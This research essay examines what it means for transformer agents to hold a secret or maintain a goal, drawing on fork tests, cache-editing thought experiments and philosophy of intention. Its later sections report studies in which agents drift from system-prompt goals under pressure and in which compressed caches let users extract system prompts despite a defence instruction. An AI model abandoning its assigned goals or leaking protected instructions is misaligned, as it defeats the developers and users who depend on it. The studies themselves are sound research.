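For each possible secret $s$, the rules of the game give one correct reply, $R(s,H_{t-1},x_t)$. Baldelli and colleagues define two conditions that a good player should meet:

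- **Hidden-state consistency:** there is some fixed secret $s$ for which every reply is correct.
- **Public underdetermination:** until the rules alone settle what the secret is, at least one other secret also fits the conversation.

The proof uses a point in the game where two secrets both fit, such as when the board shows "_ _ _ _ e" and the secret could be "apple" or "table". If the player asks whether there is a "b", the correct reply is "no" for "apple" and "yes" for "table". But the conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the chatbot assigns the same probabilities to its replies and can't guarantee the correct one in both. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that no chatbot of this kind can guarantee both conditions.

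The theorem seems to be false as stated. A chatbot that always plays "apple" needs no memory, because the word is built into its rule for replying. Every reply is correct for "apple", so it meets the consistency condition. It also meets the other condition, because "table" still fits the conversation after the player has guessed "e".

The proof doesn't justify the step from secrets that fit the conversation to secrets that the chatbot might have. "Table" fits the board, but it is never this chatbot's word, so the chatbot never has to reply correctly for it. The proof shows only that if a chatbot could have either of two secrets after exactly the same public text, it can't be sure of replying correctly for whichever one it has. The proof therefore needs a secret that the public text doesn't fix. If the secret is a function of the opening message, $s=g(x_1)$, the public text fixes it, so the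 problem doesn't arise.

A chatbot that always plays "apple" would soon become boring, but a fixed rule can also give different words in different games. The chatbot could count the letters in the player's opening message and use the total to pick a word from a list. It could also use the wording of its own first reply, which varies with sampling, so even identical openings could lead to different secret words. A player who didn't know the rule couldn't work out the word in advance.

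One could repair the theorem by requiring that even someone who knows exactly how the chatbot chooses can't tell what the secret is. The "apple" player would then fail, since that person would know its word before the game began. This may be closer to what Baldelli and colleagues have in mind, but an ordinary game of Hangman doesn't require it, because the player doesn't have the model's weights.

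The low pass rates come from how these particular models behave, not from the theorem, because a chatbot with a fixed rule could pass every fork test without any private memory. The models even have strong preferences that could serve as a rule. When asked to reveal a word, GPT-OSS 120B most often said "planet", GPT-OSS 20B "python", and Qwen3 235B "apple". But with only the conversation to go on, their answers in the separate copies rarely agreed.

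### Why don't models settle on a number?

A lack of randomness doesn't by itself explain why a model fails the fork test. Nothing random happens until the program draws a token, so a model that has to choose a number before writing anything will get the same one each time. That prevents it from making a fresh choice in every game, but a model that always computed 7 would still pass the test. A lack of randomness could cause failure only if the model, unable to choose at random, didn't choose at all.

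Alternatively, the model may choose a number, but in a layer too deep for later tokens to make much use of it. A later token might then have enough layers left to name the number but not enough to work out whether it is even and greater than fifty. Shkolnikov's results are evidence against this for the models he tested, because their answers varied even when he only asked what they had chosen. The "aquariums" test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also suggests that some models can hold a word without writing it, though in that test the prompt supplied the word.

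Perhaps models have no training in holding an unwritten choice. When a person in a training text says "I've thought of a number", nothing earlier in the text shows which number it is. The best way to predict the rest is to spread the probability over all the likely numbers and narrow it down as the person answers questions. A model that settled on 7 in advance would predict the text worse whenever the person had picked another number. So ordinary training on human text rewards a model for not committing to a choice, even when the text describes someone who has already made one.

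Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B with a penalty for moving away from the first target it named, and the share of turns at which its answer changed fell from 37% to 14%. But its answer still changed at least once in 95% of games, and it contradicted itself in every game, as it had before the training. A version trained with a different objective contradicted itself in only 14% of games, yet its answer changed almost as often as the original model's. Naming the same target each time and playing consistently seem to be partly separate skills.

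The behaviour looks like lazy choice, where the model leaves the number open until a question forces it to commit. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* gives this account, which fits most of the results, since answers vary before the model has written a choice and are nearly always stable afterwards. The account is also compatible with the explanation from training, which gives a reason why a model would put off choosing.

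However, a model can sometimes make a choice before writing it down. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear classifier to predict from a model's internal vectors whether it would call an outside tool. In some cases the classifier could predict this before the model had written any reasoning tokens. Shifting the vectors along the direction linked to this decision changed what the model did in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. But a prompt usually contains reasons for or against using a tool, while a prompt to pick a number gives no reason to prefer 3 to 8. A model may be able to make the first kind of choice early but not the second.

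### An experiment to separate the explanations

A single set of fork tests could compare these explanations, which make different predictions. The researcher would copy one conversation many times, ask for the number directly in some copies, and ask harder questions about it in others. If the model has stored the number too deep, it should name the same number every time but give conflicting answers to the harder questions. If it hasn't chosen yet, the number it names should vary too.

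The next step would be to put a random string of letters in the opening message and tell the model to base its number on that string without writing anything. If the model lacked only a source of randomness, the copies should agree, and different strings should lead to different numbers.

In a further version, the prompt would explain that other copies of the conversation will face other questions, so the model has to settle on a number now. Better results would suggest that the model could commit all along but normally delays doing so. If the instruction made no difference, the researcher could train the model to give matching answers across copies, then test it on types of question that weren't in the training data. If the model succeeded only after this training, that would suggest it had lacked practice. If it still failed, particularly on the harder questions, the depth limit would be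 more plausible.

Agreement between copies would not prove that the model had stored a number, because it could recompute the same number from the random string at a later token. To test this, the researcher could take two runs with different strings, say one that leads to 7 and one that leads to 3, and copy the cached vectors at the model's "I've thought of a number" from the second run into the first. If the model had stored its choice there, every copy of the first conversation should now answer as though the number were 3. If it was recomputing the number each time, the answers should still match 7, because the string in the first conversation hasn't changed.

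## What "maintaining a goal" could mean

Unlike a secret number, which only has to last until someone asks about it, a goal has to guide a series of choices, often long after the user stated it. So far, "goal" has meant the outcome an agent steers its choices towards. That definition doesn't specify what must be true of an agent at its fortieth choice for it to still have the goal the user gave it before the first.

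Maintaining a goal could mean at least five things, and they are easy to confuse because we would expect the same behaviour from each in an ordinary run.

### A flight booking, forty steps in

Suppose a user tells an agent to book the cheapest refundable flight from London to Lisbon on 12 May. At each step the model writes reasoning and a call to a tool, such as an airline's search page, and the program running the model adds the result to the text. The model never repeats the request in its own words, but it ticks the box for refundable fares in every search.

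By step 25 the model has found a refundable fare of £131 and a non-refundable one of £89, both on direct flights, and it writes "I'll take the £131 fare." The next fourteen steps cover passenger details, seats and payment. At step 40 the site reloads and lists all the fares again, with the £89 one at the top. The model picks the £131 fare again.

On the text account, the goal is the user's sentence. The agent maintains it as long as the sentence stays in the context and the model uses it to make each choice. At step 40, the model uses "cheapest refundable flight" again and works out that the £89 fare doesn't meet the requirement. The model can access the sentence only through the cache. More precisely, then, on this account the choice at step 40 depends on the cached vectors at the sentence's own tokens, and the model works out again at that step what the sentence requires.

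On the vector account, the model does this work once, soon after the request, and stores the result. The tokens that mark the end of the user's message might carry a vector that represents the whole request, including that a cheap nonrefundable fare doesn't count. Later steps attend to that vector and no longer need the original sentence. The agent maintains the goal as long as the vector stays in the cache and later choices depend on it.

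The reconstruction account gives the goal no particular place. At each step, the model infers from the whole transcript what it is supposed to be doing:

$$
G_t=R(x_1,\dots,x_t)
$$

Here $R$ is a computation that the weights carry out. The user's sentence is good evidence about the goal, and so are dozens of earlier steps with the refund box ticked. The model infers the goal anew at each step, and it infers the same goal at step 40 as at step 39 because it has nearly the same evidence.

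The dispositional account is about what the agent would do, wherever the goal is stored. Let $U$ be a range of things that might happen next. The agent has goal $G$ at step $t$ if

$$
P(\text{next action promotes }G\mid x_1,\dots,x_t,u)\ \text{is high for every }u\in U
$$

The agent has the goal if it would take a cheaper refundable fare that appeared at step 40, look for another refundable fare if the airline withdrew the refund on the £131 one, and try a different site if the current one crashed. It maintains the goal for as long as this remains true, even if nothing in the cache corresponds to the goal.

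Finally, the commitment account starts from the model's own words at step 25. Once it has written "I'll take the £131 fare", it treats the question of which fare to book as closed. For this to be more than a summary of the evidence, the written decision $d$ has to make a difference of its own:

$$
P(\text{act on }d\mid\text{evidence},\,d)>P(\text{act on }d\mid\text{evidence})
$$

The evidence is the rest of the transcript. A committed agent might stay with the £131 fare at step 40 even if the page also listed a refundable £129 fare that it would have picked if choosing for the first time.

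### Five tests

The table shows which fare each account predicts at step 40 after each of five interventions. Any intervention that changes the request replaces "refundable" with "direct", which makes the £89 fare the better choice.

| Test | Text | Vector | Reconstruction | Commitment | Disposition | Accounts that cannot be told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the cache from the same text | £131 | £131 | £131 | £131 | £131 | All five |
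| Change the request in the text, keep the old cache | £131 | £131 | £131 | £131 | £131 | All five |
| Change the cached vectors for the request, keep the text | £89 | £89 | £131 | £131 | No prediction | Text and vector; reconstruction and commitment |
| Give the transcript to another model | £131 | £131 | £131 | £131 | No prediction | All except disposition |
| Delete the request and rebuild the cache | No preference | No preference | £131 | £131 | No prediction | Text and vector; reconstruction and commitment |

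Rebuilding the cache restores the same vectors, so it can't distinguish between the accounts. It could reveal a goal only if the text and the weights did not determine that goal.

In the second test, until the program rebuilds the cache, the model goes on as if the user had asked for a refundable fare, even though the stored text now asks for a direct flight. If the text account were literally true, the test would produce the £89 fare. This rules out the literal version for any model that runs with a cache, without the need for an experiment.

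In the third test, a researcher takes the keys and values for the user's whole message from a run in which the user asked for a direct flight, and puts them into this run. The text and vector accounts make the same prediction here because the edit covers both the sentence and the tokens that end the message. To distinguish the accounts, the researcher could remove the cached entries for the sentence alone and leave the rest of the cache unchanged. The text account predicts that the agent would then lose the goal, while the vector account predicts that the agent would keep it. The researcher would first have to find the vector, which may have copies at several positions.

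A second model receives only the text, not the first model's vectors, but it computes its own vectors from the same request. The predictions of £131 assume that the second model follows instructions and treats the earlier decision as its own.

Reconstruction and commitment make the same predictions on all five tests, but their predictions would differ if the £131 fare sold out after the researcher had deleted the request. A model that reconstructs its goal should look for another refundable fare, because its earlier searches all had the refundable box ticked. A model with only its written decision to go on wouldn't know what to look for next. Real agents often restate the task in their reasoning, so the researcher would have to delete those restatements too. Otherwise the text account would also predict £131.

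The dispositional account makes no prediction in the last three tests because, on this account, the agent's choices determine whether it still has the goal. The account is therefore compatible with any of the other four accounts. A model could have the right disposition because it consults the user's sentence, or because it stored a vector. A stronger version holds that no inner item corresponds to the goal at all. It predicts that no edit to a few vectors will change the agent's goal without also changing the rest of its behaviour.

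### The argument that a transformer only re-reads

A sceptic can argue that none of this amounts to maintaining a goal:

1. To maintain a goal, a system needs a state that persists and is more than a record of what has happened.
2. Between tokens, a transformer has only a record.
3. So a transformer re-reads its goal at each step and does not maintain it.

Mozer and colleagues come close to this when they call looking up earlier tokens "conceptually distinct" from maintaining a state that changes with events. But they are writing about how models track a situation, and don't draw the conclusion about goals.

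The second premise is true of the cache if "record" means something that past events completely determine. If it means something inert, like a diary that has no effect until someone opens it, the premise is doubtful, given the cache edits that led vgel and colleagues to call transformers stateful. A sceptic might answer that attention is how the network reads the record, and an entry indeed has no effect if no head gives it any weight. But then whether a given entry is inert depends on what the model does with it, and we can't determine that from the architecture alone.

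That leaves the first premise, a claim about goals in general. Philosophers have worked on it for decades, mostly with people in mind.

### Wanting as a disposition

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. It credits Michael Smith with a clear statement of this view. In Robert Stalnaker's version, quoted in the blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Under both versions, an agent that misreads the refund terms and books a nonrefundable flight can still want a refundable one.

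If this theory is right, the first premise is false. A disposition needs a basis, as the fragility of a glass depends on how its molecules bond, but the theory doesn't require that basis to be more than a record. Fixed weights and a transcript would be enough if together they produce the right actions in a wide enough range of cases.

Critics reply that the theory counts some dispositions as desires when they aren't. A person who stutters is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to. Smith's version avoids this example, because people don't stutter as a means to anything, but the philosopher Dennis Stampe found a harder case. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and the belief makes her serve that way. *On Desire 2018* describes another objection, about a man called Radioman. A demon has put a chip in his brain that makes him turn on any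 radio he believes he can turn on.

A model could also have something like a tic. If training had taught it only to tick any box labelled "refundable", it would do well on the site in the example but fail on one that gave the refund terms in a paragraph of small print. Testing it over a wide enough range $U$ would therefore reveal the tic. Radioman, by contrast, turns radios on wherever he is, but he seems to have no sense that a playing radio is worth having. This is a problem for anyone who says that such a disposition is a desire. It matters less for goals in the working sense, because Radioman does steer towards having radios on.

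The conditions that trigger a disposition can also be too broad. Milligan warns in *Whimsical Desires* that everyone with a desire would then trivially have the disposition, since they would bring about what they want if they were able to. Similarly, if a researcher can excuse every failure by saying that the agent would have booked the right fare in better circumstances, no agent can fail the test. The researcher therefore has to fix $U$ before running the test.

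The sceptic might still ask what the agent wants while it waits for the airline's server, when the network isn't computing anything. The same question arises about people. The *Desire* article describes Ben, who wants a new pair of skates for two or three months but seldom thinks about them. Philosophers call this a standing desire, and some hold that it is only a disposition to produce desires from time to time. The reconstruction account describes a transformer in much the same way. Against this view, the article argues that standing desires help explain what people do. Nora notices a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen because she already wanted to know what tea he had. Similarly, "it wants a refundable fare" explains why the agent passes over the £89 fare when the page reloads, even if the network wasn't computing anything a second earlier.

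Someone can reject the first premise and still accept the idea of an inner state. Functionalists hold that a desire is an internal state that plays enough of the right causal roles, and the vector account would supply such a state. Interpretationists hold that a desire belongs to the whole creature, and that we attribute it because it makes sense of the creature's behaviour. So an interpretationist could say, without knowing what is in the cache, that the agent wants a refundable fare, while a functionalist would want to examine the cache first.

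Some philosophers go further and deny that intending is a mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a view, which Michael Thompson developed from Elizabeth Anscombe's work, on which to intend to do something is already to be on the way to doing it, however little one has done. On this view, the agent that is forty steps into booking a flight intends to book it simply because it is in the process of booking it.

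The same article raises two difficulties, and both apply to the agent. The first is that when a man means to walk home by the shortest route but takes a wrong turn, it is hard to explain what makes the turn wrong unless his intention is separate from what he is doing. The agent makes the same kind of mistake when it misreads the terms and books a non-refundable fare, although in that case one can compare the booking with the user's request, which is still in the text. The second is that people also intend *not* to do things. "Don't pay for a fare without a refund" is a reasonable goal, but it doesn't name an action that anyone could be on the way to performing.

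### Intentions that settle a question

The philosopher Michael Bratman is more helpful to the sceptic. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he argues that people are "planning creatures" and that their intentions are distinct states of mind, not reducible to desires and beliefs. Part of his evidence is that we expect intentions to be consistent in a way that desires needn't be. I can want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper, knowing that I can't do both, but it would be irrational to *intend* both. He also notes that "plan" can mean either an abstract structure or a state of the person who has the plan. An itinerary in a wastepaper basket is a plan in the abstract sense, even if nobody plans to follow it. In the same way, "I'll take the £131 fare" could appear in a transcript without expressing anyone's intention.

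So Bratman would presumably agree that having a plan takes more than a record. His *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) makes it clearer what else it takes. He gives two reasons why people decide in advance. Deliberation takes time and other resources, so people can't leave all of it until the moment of action, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities.

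An intention then shapes further thinking. It raises new questions about means, such as how to pay for the ticket, and rules out options that conflict with it, such as a train that reaches the airport after the flight has left. When the time comes, it normally controls what the person does. It also resists reconsideration, which Bratman calls "a defining feature of intention". This resistance is a disposition. A person who has settled on a plan will normally not reopen the question unless something relevant changes.

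These are all roles that a state plays, and none requires a particular kind of storage. Text that the model reads at each step could play them in combination with the weights. Bratman's account therefore supports the first premise only in part. It requires more than an inert record, but nothing that the transcript leaves undetermined.

Whether a transformer agent meets the requirement depends on what it does when circumstances change. Bratman's example is a person who has chosen the theatre over a concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than expected. He would have to reconsider if he learned that the play was sold out, but would have no cause to if he learned of a further reason to see it. A higher price lies in between, and reconsidering is sensible only if the likely gain outweighs the effort of working everything out again. An agent can therefore reasonably carry out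 an intention that it would not have formed if it had started from scratch.

The flight agent could face the same range of cases at step 40. If the £131 fare has sold out, it has to reconsider its plan. If a refundable fare has appeared at £60, the saving is worth fourteen steps of form-filling. If the new fare is £129, the saving probably isn't worth it, and a committed agent would carry on with the £131 booking. The user asked for the cheapest refundable flight, though, so commitment to a plan can work against the goal the plan was meant to serve.

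Bratman contrasts his view with Donald Davidson's, on which an intention is "like an interim report" of what one currently judges best. If that judgement changes, one has no general reason to keep the old intention. The reconstruction account is close to Davidson's view, with a new report at every step.

A researcher could test which view fits a particular model by running step 40 many times with the £129 fare on the page, half of them with "I'll take the £131 fare" in the transcript and half without it. The steps spent filling in the form would have to be removed from both versions, because they also reveal which fare the model chose. If the line makes no difference, the decision was only an interim report. If the model sticks with £131 more often when the line is there, the decision itself has some influence on what the model does later.

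Even then, the model might only be copying a pattern, since language models tend to continue a text consistently with what came before. Bratman's distinction between stability and stubbornness helps here too. The researcher could lower the new fare from £129 to £60. A committed agent should switch once the saving is large enough, while a model that only repeats itself would keep the £131 fare throughout.

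Shkolnikov found that models nearly always kept a choice once they had written it down. This is relevant because Bratman says that intentions sometimes settle matters between equally attractive options. But the experiment gave the models no reason to change their minds, so it doesn't show how they would weigh a written choice against a better option.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that chatbots have intentions. Philosophers generally distinguish intentions from mere objectives using theories of bounded rationality, which describe how agents with limited time and resources should think. Engineers tend instead to describe an agent as choosing the action that maximizes some measure of reward. An ideal agent of that kind could work out the best action at every moment, so it wouldn't need Bratman's plans. But a transformer agent has limited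 depth and a limited context window, and it uses reasoning tokens and tool calls when it reopens a question. Bratman's reason for having intentions therefore applies to it, even if it turns out not to have any.

### Commitment in artificial agents

Researchers in artificial intelligence took up these ideas early. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) described an agent design in which a major role of plans was to limit further reasoning. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, formally specified commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Their central idea is the persistent goal, which *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) explains as one that an agent keeps until it believes the goal is achieved or unattainable. The flight agent would keep searching until it had a confirmation or believed that no refundable fare was left. This simple form of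 the definition doesn't cover the case where the user cancels the trip.

*Proactive AI* (2026) applies both theories to chat systems that plan future messages. The system represents each message explicitly, along with occasions for reconsidering it. Such a schedule would also be a record, but a program would act on it when the time comes.

In his 1992 paper, Bratman suggests that a designer could make an artificial agent stick to its plans more stubbornly than a person reasonably can. His example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you really intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill but not kill you. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon you have no reason to drink. If you can foresee that you won't drink, it is hard to see how you could intend to. Bratman thinks a reflective person can't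 justify drinking just because a general policy of sticking to plans brings good results. But a designer who cares only about how well the agent does over time could build that policy in, and the agent would collect the money.

No one writes such a policy into a transformer by hand. If training produces one, it exists in the weights as a tendency to treat certain written decisions as settled. The commitment account would then describe one part of the agent's disposition, and the two accounts would be compatible.

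Commitment also requires more than the working definition of a goal does. In another of Bratman's examples, from 1984, a man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but trying for both improves his chance of hitting one. He is aiming at each target, yet it would be irrational for him to intend to hit both. Similarly, an agent might try to book seats with two airlines, knowing that the user will pay for only one. Each booking would be a goal, but the agent wouldn't be committed to either. So a transformer that could never form the kind of intention Bratman describes might still maintain goals.

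### Human memory and the past

The sceptic could reply that people don't need a transcript to maintain a goal. When a woman decides on Monday to fly home on Sunday, the decision changes something in her, whereas processing a request doesn't change a transformer's weights.

But past events shape her present state too. Mozer and colleagues suggest modelling the mind with the same kind of rule as a recurrent network, in which each state depends on the previous state and the new input. On this model, her state on Friday follows from her starting state and everything that has happened to her since. A more realistic model would add some randomness, but those random events would also be in the past by Friday. If a state counted as a mere record whenever past events determined it, human memory would be a record and, by the first premise, nobody could maintain a goal, so the sceptic needs a narrower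 meaning of "record".

One way to define a record is as something that can be rebuilt from another source. A program can rebuild a transformer's cache in seconds, whereas nobody could rebuild the woman's memory, because no one has a list of everything that ever happened to her. The difference is real, but it's odd to make her intention depend on it. Suppose someone had secretly recorded every signal that reached her brain, and a machine could reconstruct her present state from the recording. She would still intend to fly home on Sunday, because the recording wouldn't change what her memory does.

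Another possible basis for distinguishing between maintaining a goal and re-reading it is how the information is held. A brain keeps the effects of its inputs and loses most of the inputs themselves, while a transformer keeps an entry for every token and works from all of them. This is a better basis, and it is close to what Mozer and colleagues have in mind. It would mean that a recurrent network could maintain a goal where a transformer with identical behaviour could not. It would also mean that a man who keeps his appointments only because he checks his diary every hour is re-reading, though most of us would still say that he means to keep them.

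### Which disagreements are about facts?

If two people agree about what the agent would do after every possible change to its text, cache and weights, but disagree about whether it "maintains" its goal, they are disagreeing about what the word means. Several of the disputes above are like this. If a second model receives the transcript and goes on to book the £131 fare, one can say that it has the same goal or a new goal with the same content. One can also say that an agent has its goal while it waits for the server or that it gets the goal back when it resumes. The choice of words can still have consequences, for example if a law held companies responsible for their agents' goals, but no experiment could show that one choice was correct.

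Other questions do have answers that an experiment could find:

- Does the choice at step 40 depend on the cached entries for the user's sentence, or on a summary that the model stored somewhere else?
- If every statement of the goal disappeared, would the model work it out from its earlier actions?
- Does a written decision carry any weight beyond the evidence for it?
- In how wide a range of circumstances does the agent keep steering towards the same outcome?

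The answers may differ between models, and between goals within the same model. For example, an agent might look back at the user's exact words for an unusual condition, such as that the ticket be refundable, but infer from its own earlier steps that it is booking a flight.

The third question gives the sceptic a better argument than the one about records. The sceptic can argue that a system maintains a goal only if it gives its earlier decisions some weight when it decides again, and that a transformer makes each decision afresh from the evidence. The first premise is Bratman's view, and the second is close to Davidson's. The architecture doesn't settle whether the second premise is true, because the earlier decision is part of the text the model works from, and training could have taught the model either to follow it or to treat it as one more piece of evidence.

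## What happens to a goal when text or cache entries are removed or replaced

In the flight example, the agent still had its whole transcript and cache at step 40. In practice, agents often have less, because the service running the model may drop its reasoning tokens, a program short of memory may delete cache entries, or a different model may take over partway through a task. Companies do these things to save money or memory, but the results also give some evidence about what an agent's goal depends on.

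### Reasoning dropped between turns

A turn runs from a user's message to the end of the model's answer, including any tool calls. Within a turn, OpenAI and Anthropic both want developers to keep the reasoning. In *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, Anthropic tells them to send every reasoning block back unedited with the tool results, because the model is still in the middle of one answer.

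OpenAI and Anthropic now keep the reasoning from earlier turns by default on their newer models. OpenAI keeps it for the GPT-5.6 models and drops it for models released before them. Anthropic keeps it for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models. With older Claude models, Anthropic drops it when the user sends the next message. Baldelli and colleagues, who ran the Hangman fork tests, called keeping all the reasoning impractical because it takes up so much of the context window.

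The services encrypt the reasoning they return, so users still see at most a summary (for Claude, one written by a different model). A goal that appears only in the reasoning can therefore be in the text the model works from but missing from the transcript the user sees.

When a service drops reasoning, it also has to rebuild the cache from that point on, so the new vectors for the visible answer are computed without the reasoning. Suppose the flight agent decides in its reasoning to avoid one airline because the refund terms are vague, and then lists flights on other airlines. If the user next asks about evening flights, the model still has the goal of finding a refundable fare, but it may suggest the airline it had ruled out, because it has lost that part of its plan.

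This fits developers' advice. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that ordinary conversations, unlike turns with tool calls, don't need the earlier reasoning, because OpenAI trains its models to do their best without it. An older OpenAI interface discards reasoning after every request. Its documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Chat Completion API with reasoning Models*, says that most tasks don't suffer, but some complex ones with many tool calls go better when the reasoning is kept. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), MiniMax blamed user-reported failures of its M2 model on software that didn't pass the model's reasoning back to it.

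These are developers' general statements about their own products, so it is hard to judge from them how much an agent's benchmark score would drop. The Hangman games do give a measured effect, since models that nearly always failed the fork tests without their earlier reasoning usually passed with it. But the secret word was only in the reasoning, whereas an agent's goal is usually in a user's message.

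The Hangman result supports the text account, the view that a goal lasts as long as the text stating it. The model had little chance of reconstructing its word, because several words fitted the remaining text. The evidence from agents is weaker because dropped reasoning contains facts and half-finished calculations as well as plans. An agent that does worse without it may have lost a tool's result but still be pursuing the same goal. Training also matters, since a model trained without its old reasoning should do better when that reasoning is removed than one that always had it.

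### Deleted cache entries

A program can also delete cache entries and leave the text alone. The instructions are still in the log, but the model can no longer attend to the parts whose entries were deleted. The rule the program uses to choose which entries to delete is called an eviction policy.

Qasim and colleagues tested five such policies on two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The program kept between 32 and 384 entries of a 512-token context while the model wrote 50 tokens. At most 28% of those tokens matched what the model wrote with a full cache, even when the program kept three-quarters of the entries, and in the worst case only 5% matched.

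Since 28% of 50 tokens is 14 tokens, two answers could agree for 14 tokens, then differ over a choice between "large" and "big", and still give the same information. Another of the paper's tests shows that task performance can hold steady while text prediction gets worse. When SmolLM2-135M could attend to only the last 64 tokens, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 26.5 to 65.3. Its score on the HellaSwag multiple-choice test stayed at 39.4%, though many of those questions may have been short enough to lose little. The 5% to 28% figure comes from only five prompts, with no task for the model to complete, so it can't show whether eviction makes a model abandon a goal.

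In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025), Chen, Geh and colleagues measured whether models still follow their instructions after some cache entries are deleted. They tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a rule about length or format. They applied five eviction policies to the cache entries for the instructions only, and varied the compression ratio, the fraction of those entries deleted.

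Some instructions failed much sooner than others. In prompts with several instructions, the models nearly always followed those about which language to write in when compression was light, but compliance fell quickly as the compression ratio rose. This is partly because some instructions are harder to follow from an incomplete set of entries, since instructions also failed at different rates when a prompt contained only one. But the differences were larger with several instructions, because the policies deleted more of some instructions than of others.

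Chen and colleagues then studied system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Each contained a defence, which told the model not to reveal its instructions, followed by a directive about how to answer. The user either made an ordinary request or asked the model to reveal its instructions.

The defence failed before the directive did. As the compression ratio rose, the models revealed more and more of the directive's text, but they kept following the directive even at very high ratios. At the highest ratios they revealed less, because they had lost too much of the text to repeat it. When the directive came first, it deteriorated quickly instead, though the pattern was not an exact reversal.

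The policies had mostly deleted entries from whichever instruction came first. StreamingLLM and SnapKV, which kept far more of the directive than of the defence, were the most likely to leak. It also mattered which entries were deleted. K-Norm deleted about equally from both instructions but still did badly because it deleted important entries. When Chen and colleagues protected a few hand-picked keywords from deletion, at the same compression ratio, the defence worked better and the model followed the directive almost as well as before.

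This is close to removing only the cached entries for a goal's own words, which would test the text account against the vector account. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, including the last tokens of the system prompt. Those last tokens come after the defence, and the model computed their vectors while it could still attend to the whole defence. If it had stored a usable summary of the defence in those vectors, the defence should have kept working. It failed, which suggests that these models need the entries for the words themselves, as the text account predicts.

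The evidence isn't conclusive, because the policies also deleted other entries, which could have included a summary. Deleting entries also changes the attention weights on all the others, which may disturb the model in ways unrelated to the instruction. And because the user has just asked the model to reveal its prompt, even a slight weakening of the defence could be enough to make it comply. Partial deletion might do less harm to a goal that no later message opposes.

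### Drift with the goal still in the text

Agents can also stray from a goal when nobody has removed anything. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied this with four models from 2024, each managing a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt, which stayed in the context throughout, told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news stories and emails that pushed it towards the other goal but contained no instruction to switch.

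They measured drift by comparing each run with a baseline without that pressure. If the share of its budget that an agent put into stocks that suited its goal was 80% in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores after 30 steps were 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt also called this the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other one. The goal was in the text with either prompt, so its wording affected how closely the agent followed it.

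When the goal was profit, the more capable models drifted further. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Arike and colleagues also noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to have. So a model may have drifted because its training already inclined it towards the other goal, and the emails gave it a reason to act on that. The plain prompt also didn't specify how to weigh profit against other concerns, so some of this apparent drift could be a reasonable reading of incomplete instructions.

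In a different set-up, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily and then return to low emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially when the temporary phase lasted 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still returned to its original goal almost perfectly after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. The agents were generally worse at selling the stocks they had bought in the first phase than at buying the right ones afterwards.

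Distance from the system prompt doesn't explain the drift on its own. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token, while keeping the pressure in the second phase. Drift was much lower in almost every case.

They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own replies and tool calls with random strings. The more random strings the agent saw, the more it drifted. Arike and colleagues take this as a sign that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. The measure is also flawed, because an agent that copies random strings can't call its tools and so gets the maximum drift score without pursuing any other goal.

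At the end of each run that combined pressure with a temporary goal, the researchers asked the agent what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini usually did. The reconstruction account would predict this if GPT-4o mini treated its past trades as evidence of its goal and gave them more weight than the system prompt. But the model could also have copied its earlier trades without any goal guiding it, and worked out an answer from the transcript only when asked.

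*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025. Under pressure alone, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The system prompt was more explicit than the earlier ones, which may have helped, but GPT-4o mini still drifted with the same prompt.

The newer models were less reliable after a temporary goal that lasted 32 steps. They consistently recognised when to switch goals, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still drifted afterwards. So an agent can have the right goal in its context and identify it correctly, but fail to act on it fully.

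Menon and colleagues also tested whether the models that resist drift are those that give most weight to the system prompt, by adding a user message that contradicted it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B did so next most often, even though it was among the models most prone to drift elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently followed the user. Evidently, a model that follows the system prompt in an open conflict can still drift under the slower influence of its own history.

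### A transcript handed to another model

In a handover, the second model receives the first model's tokens but none of its vectors. If it then pursues the first model's goal, the text was enough to convey that goal without those vectors.

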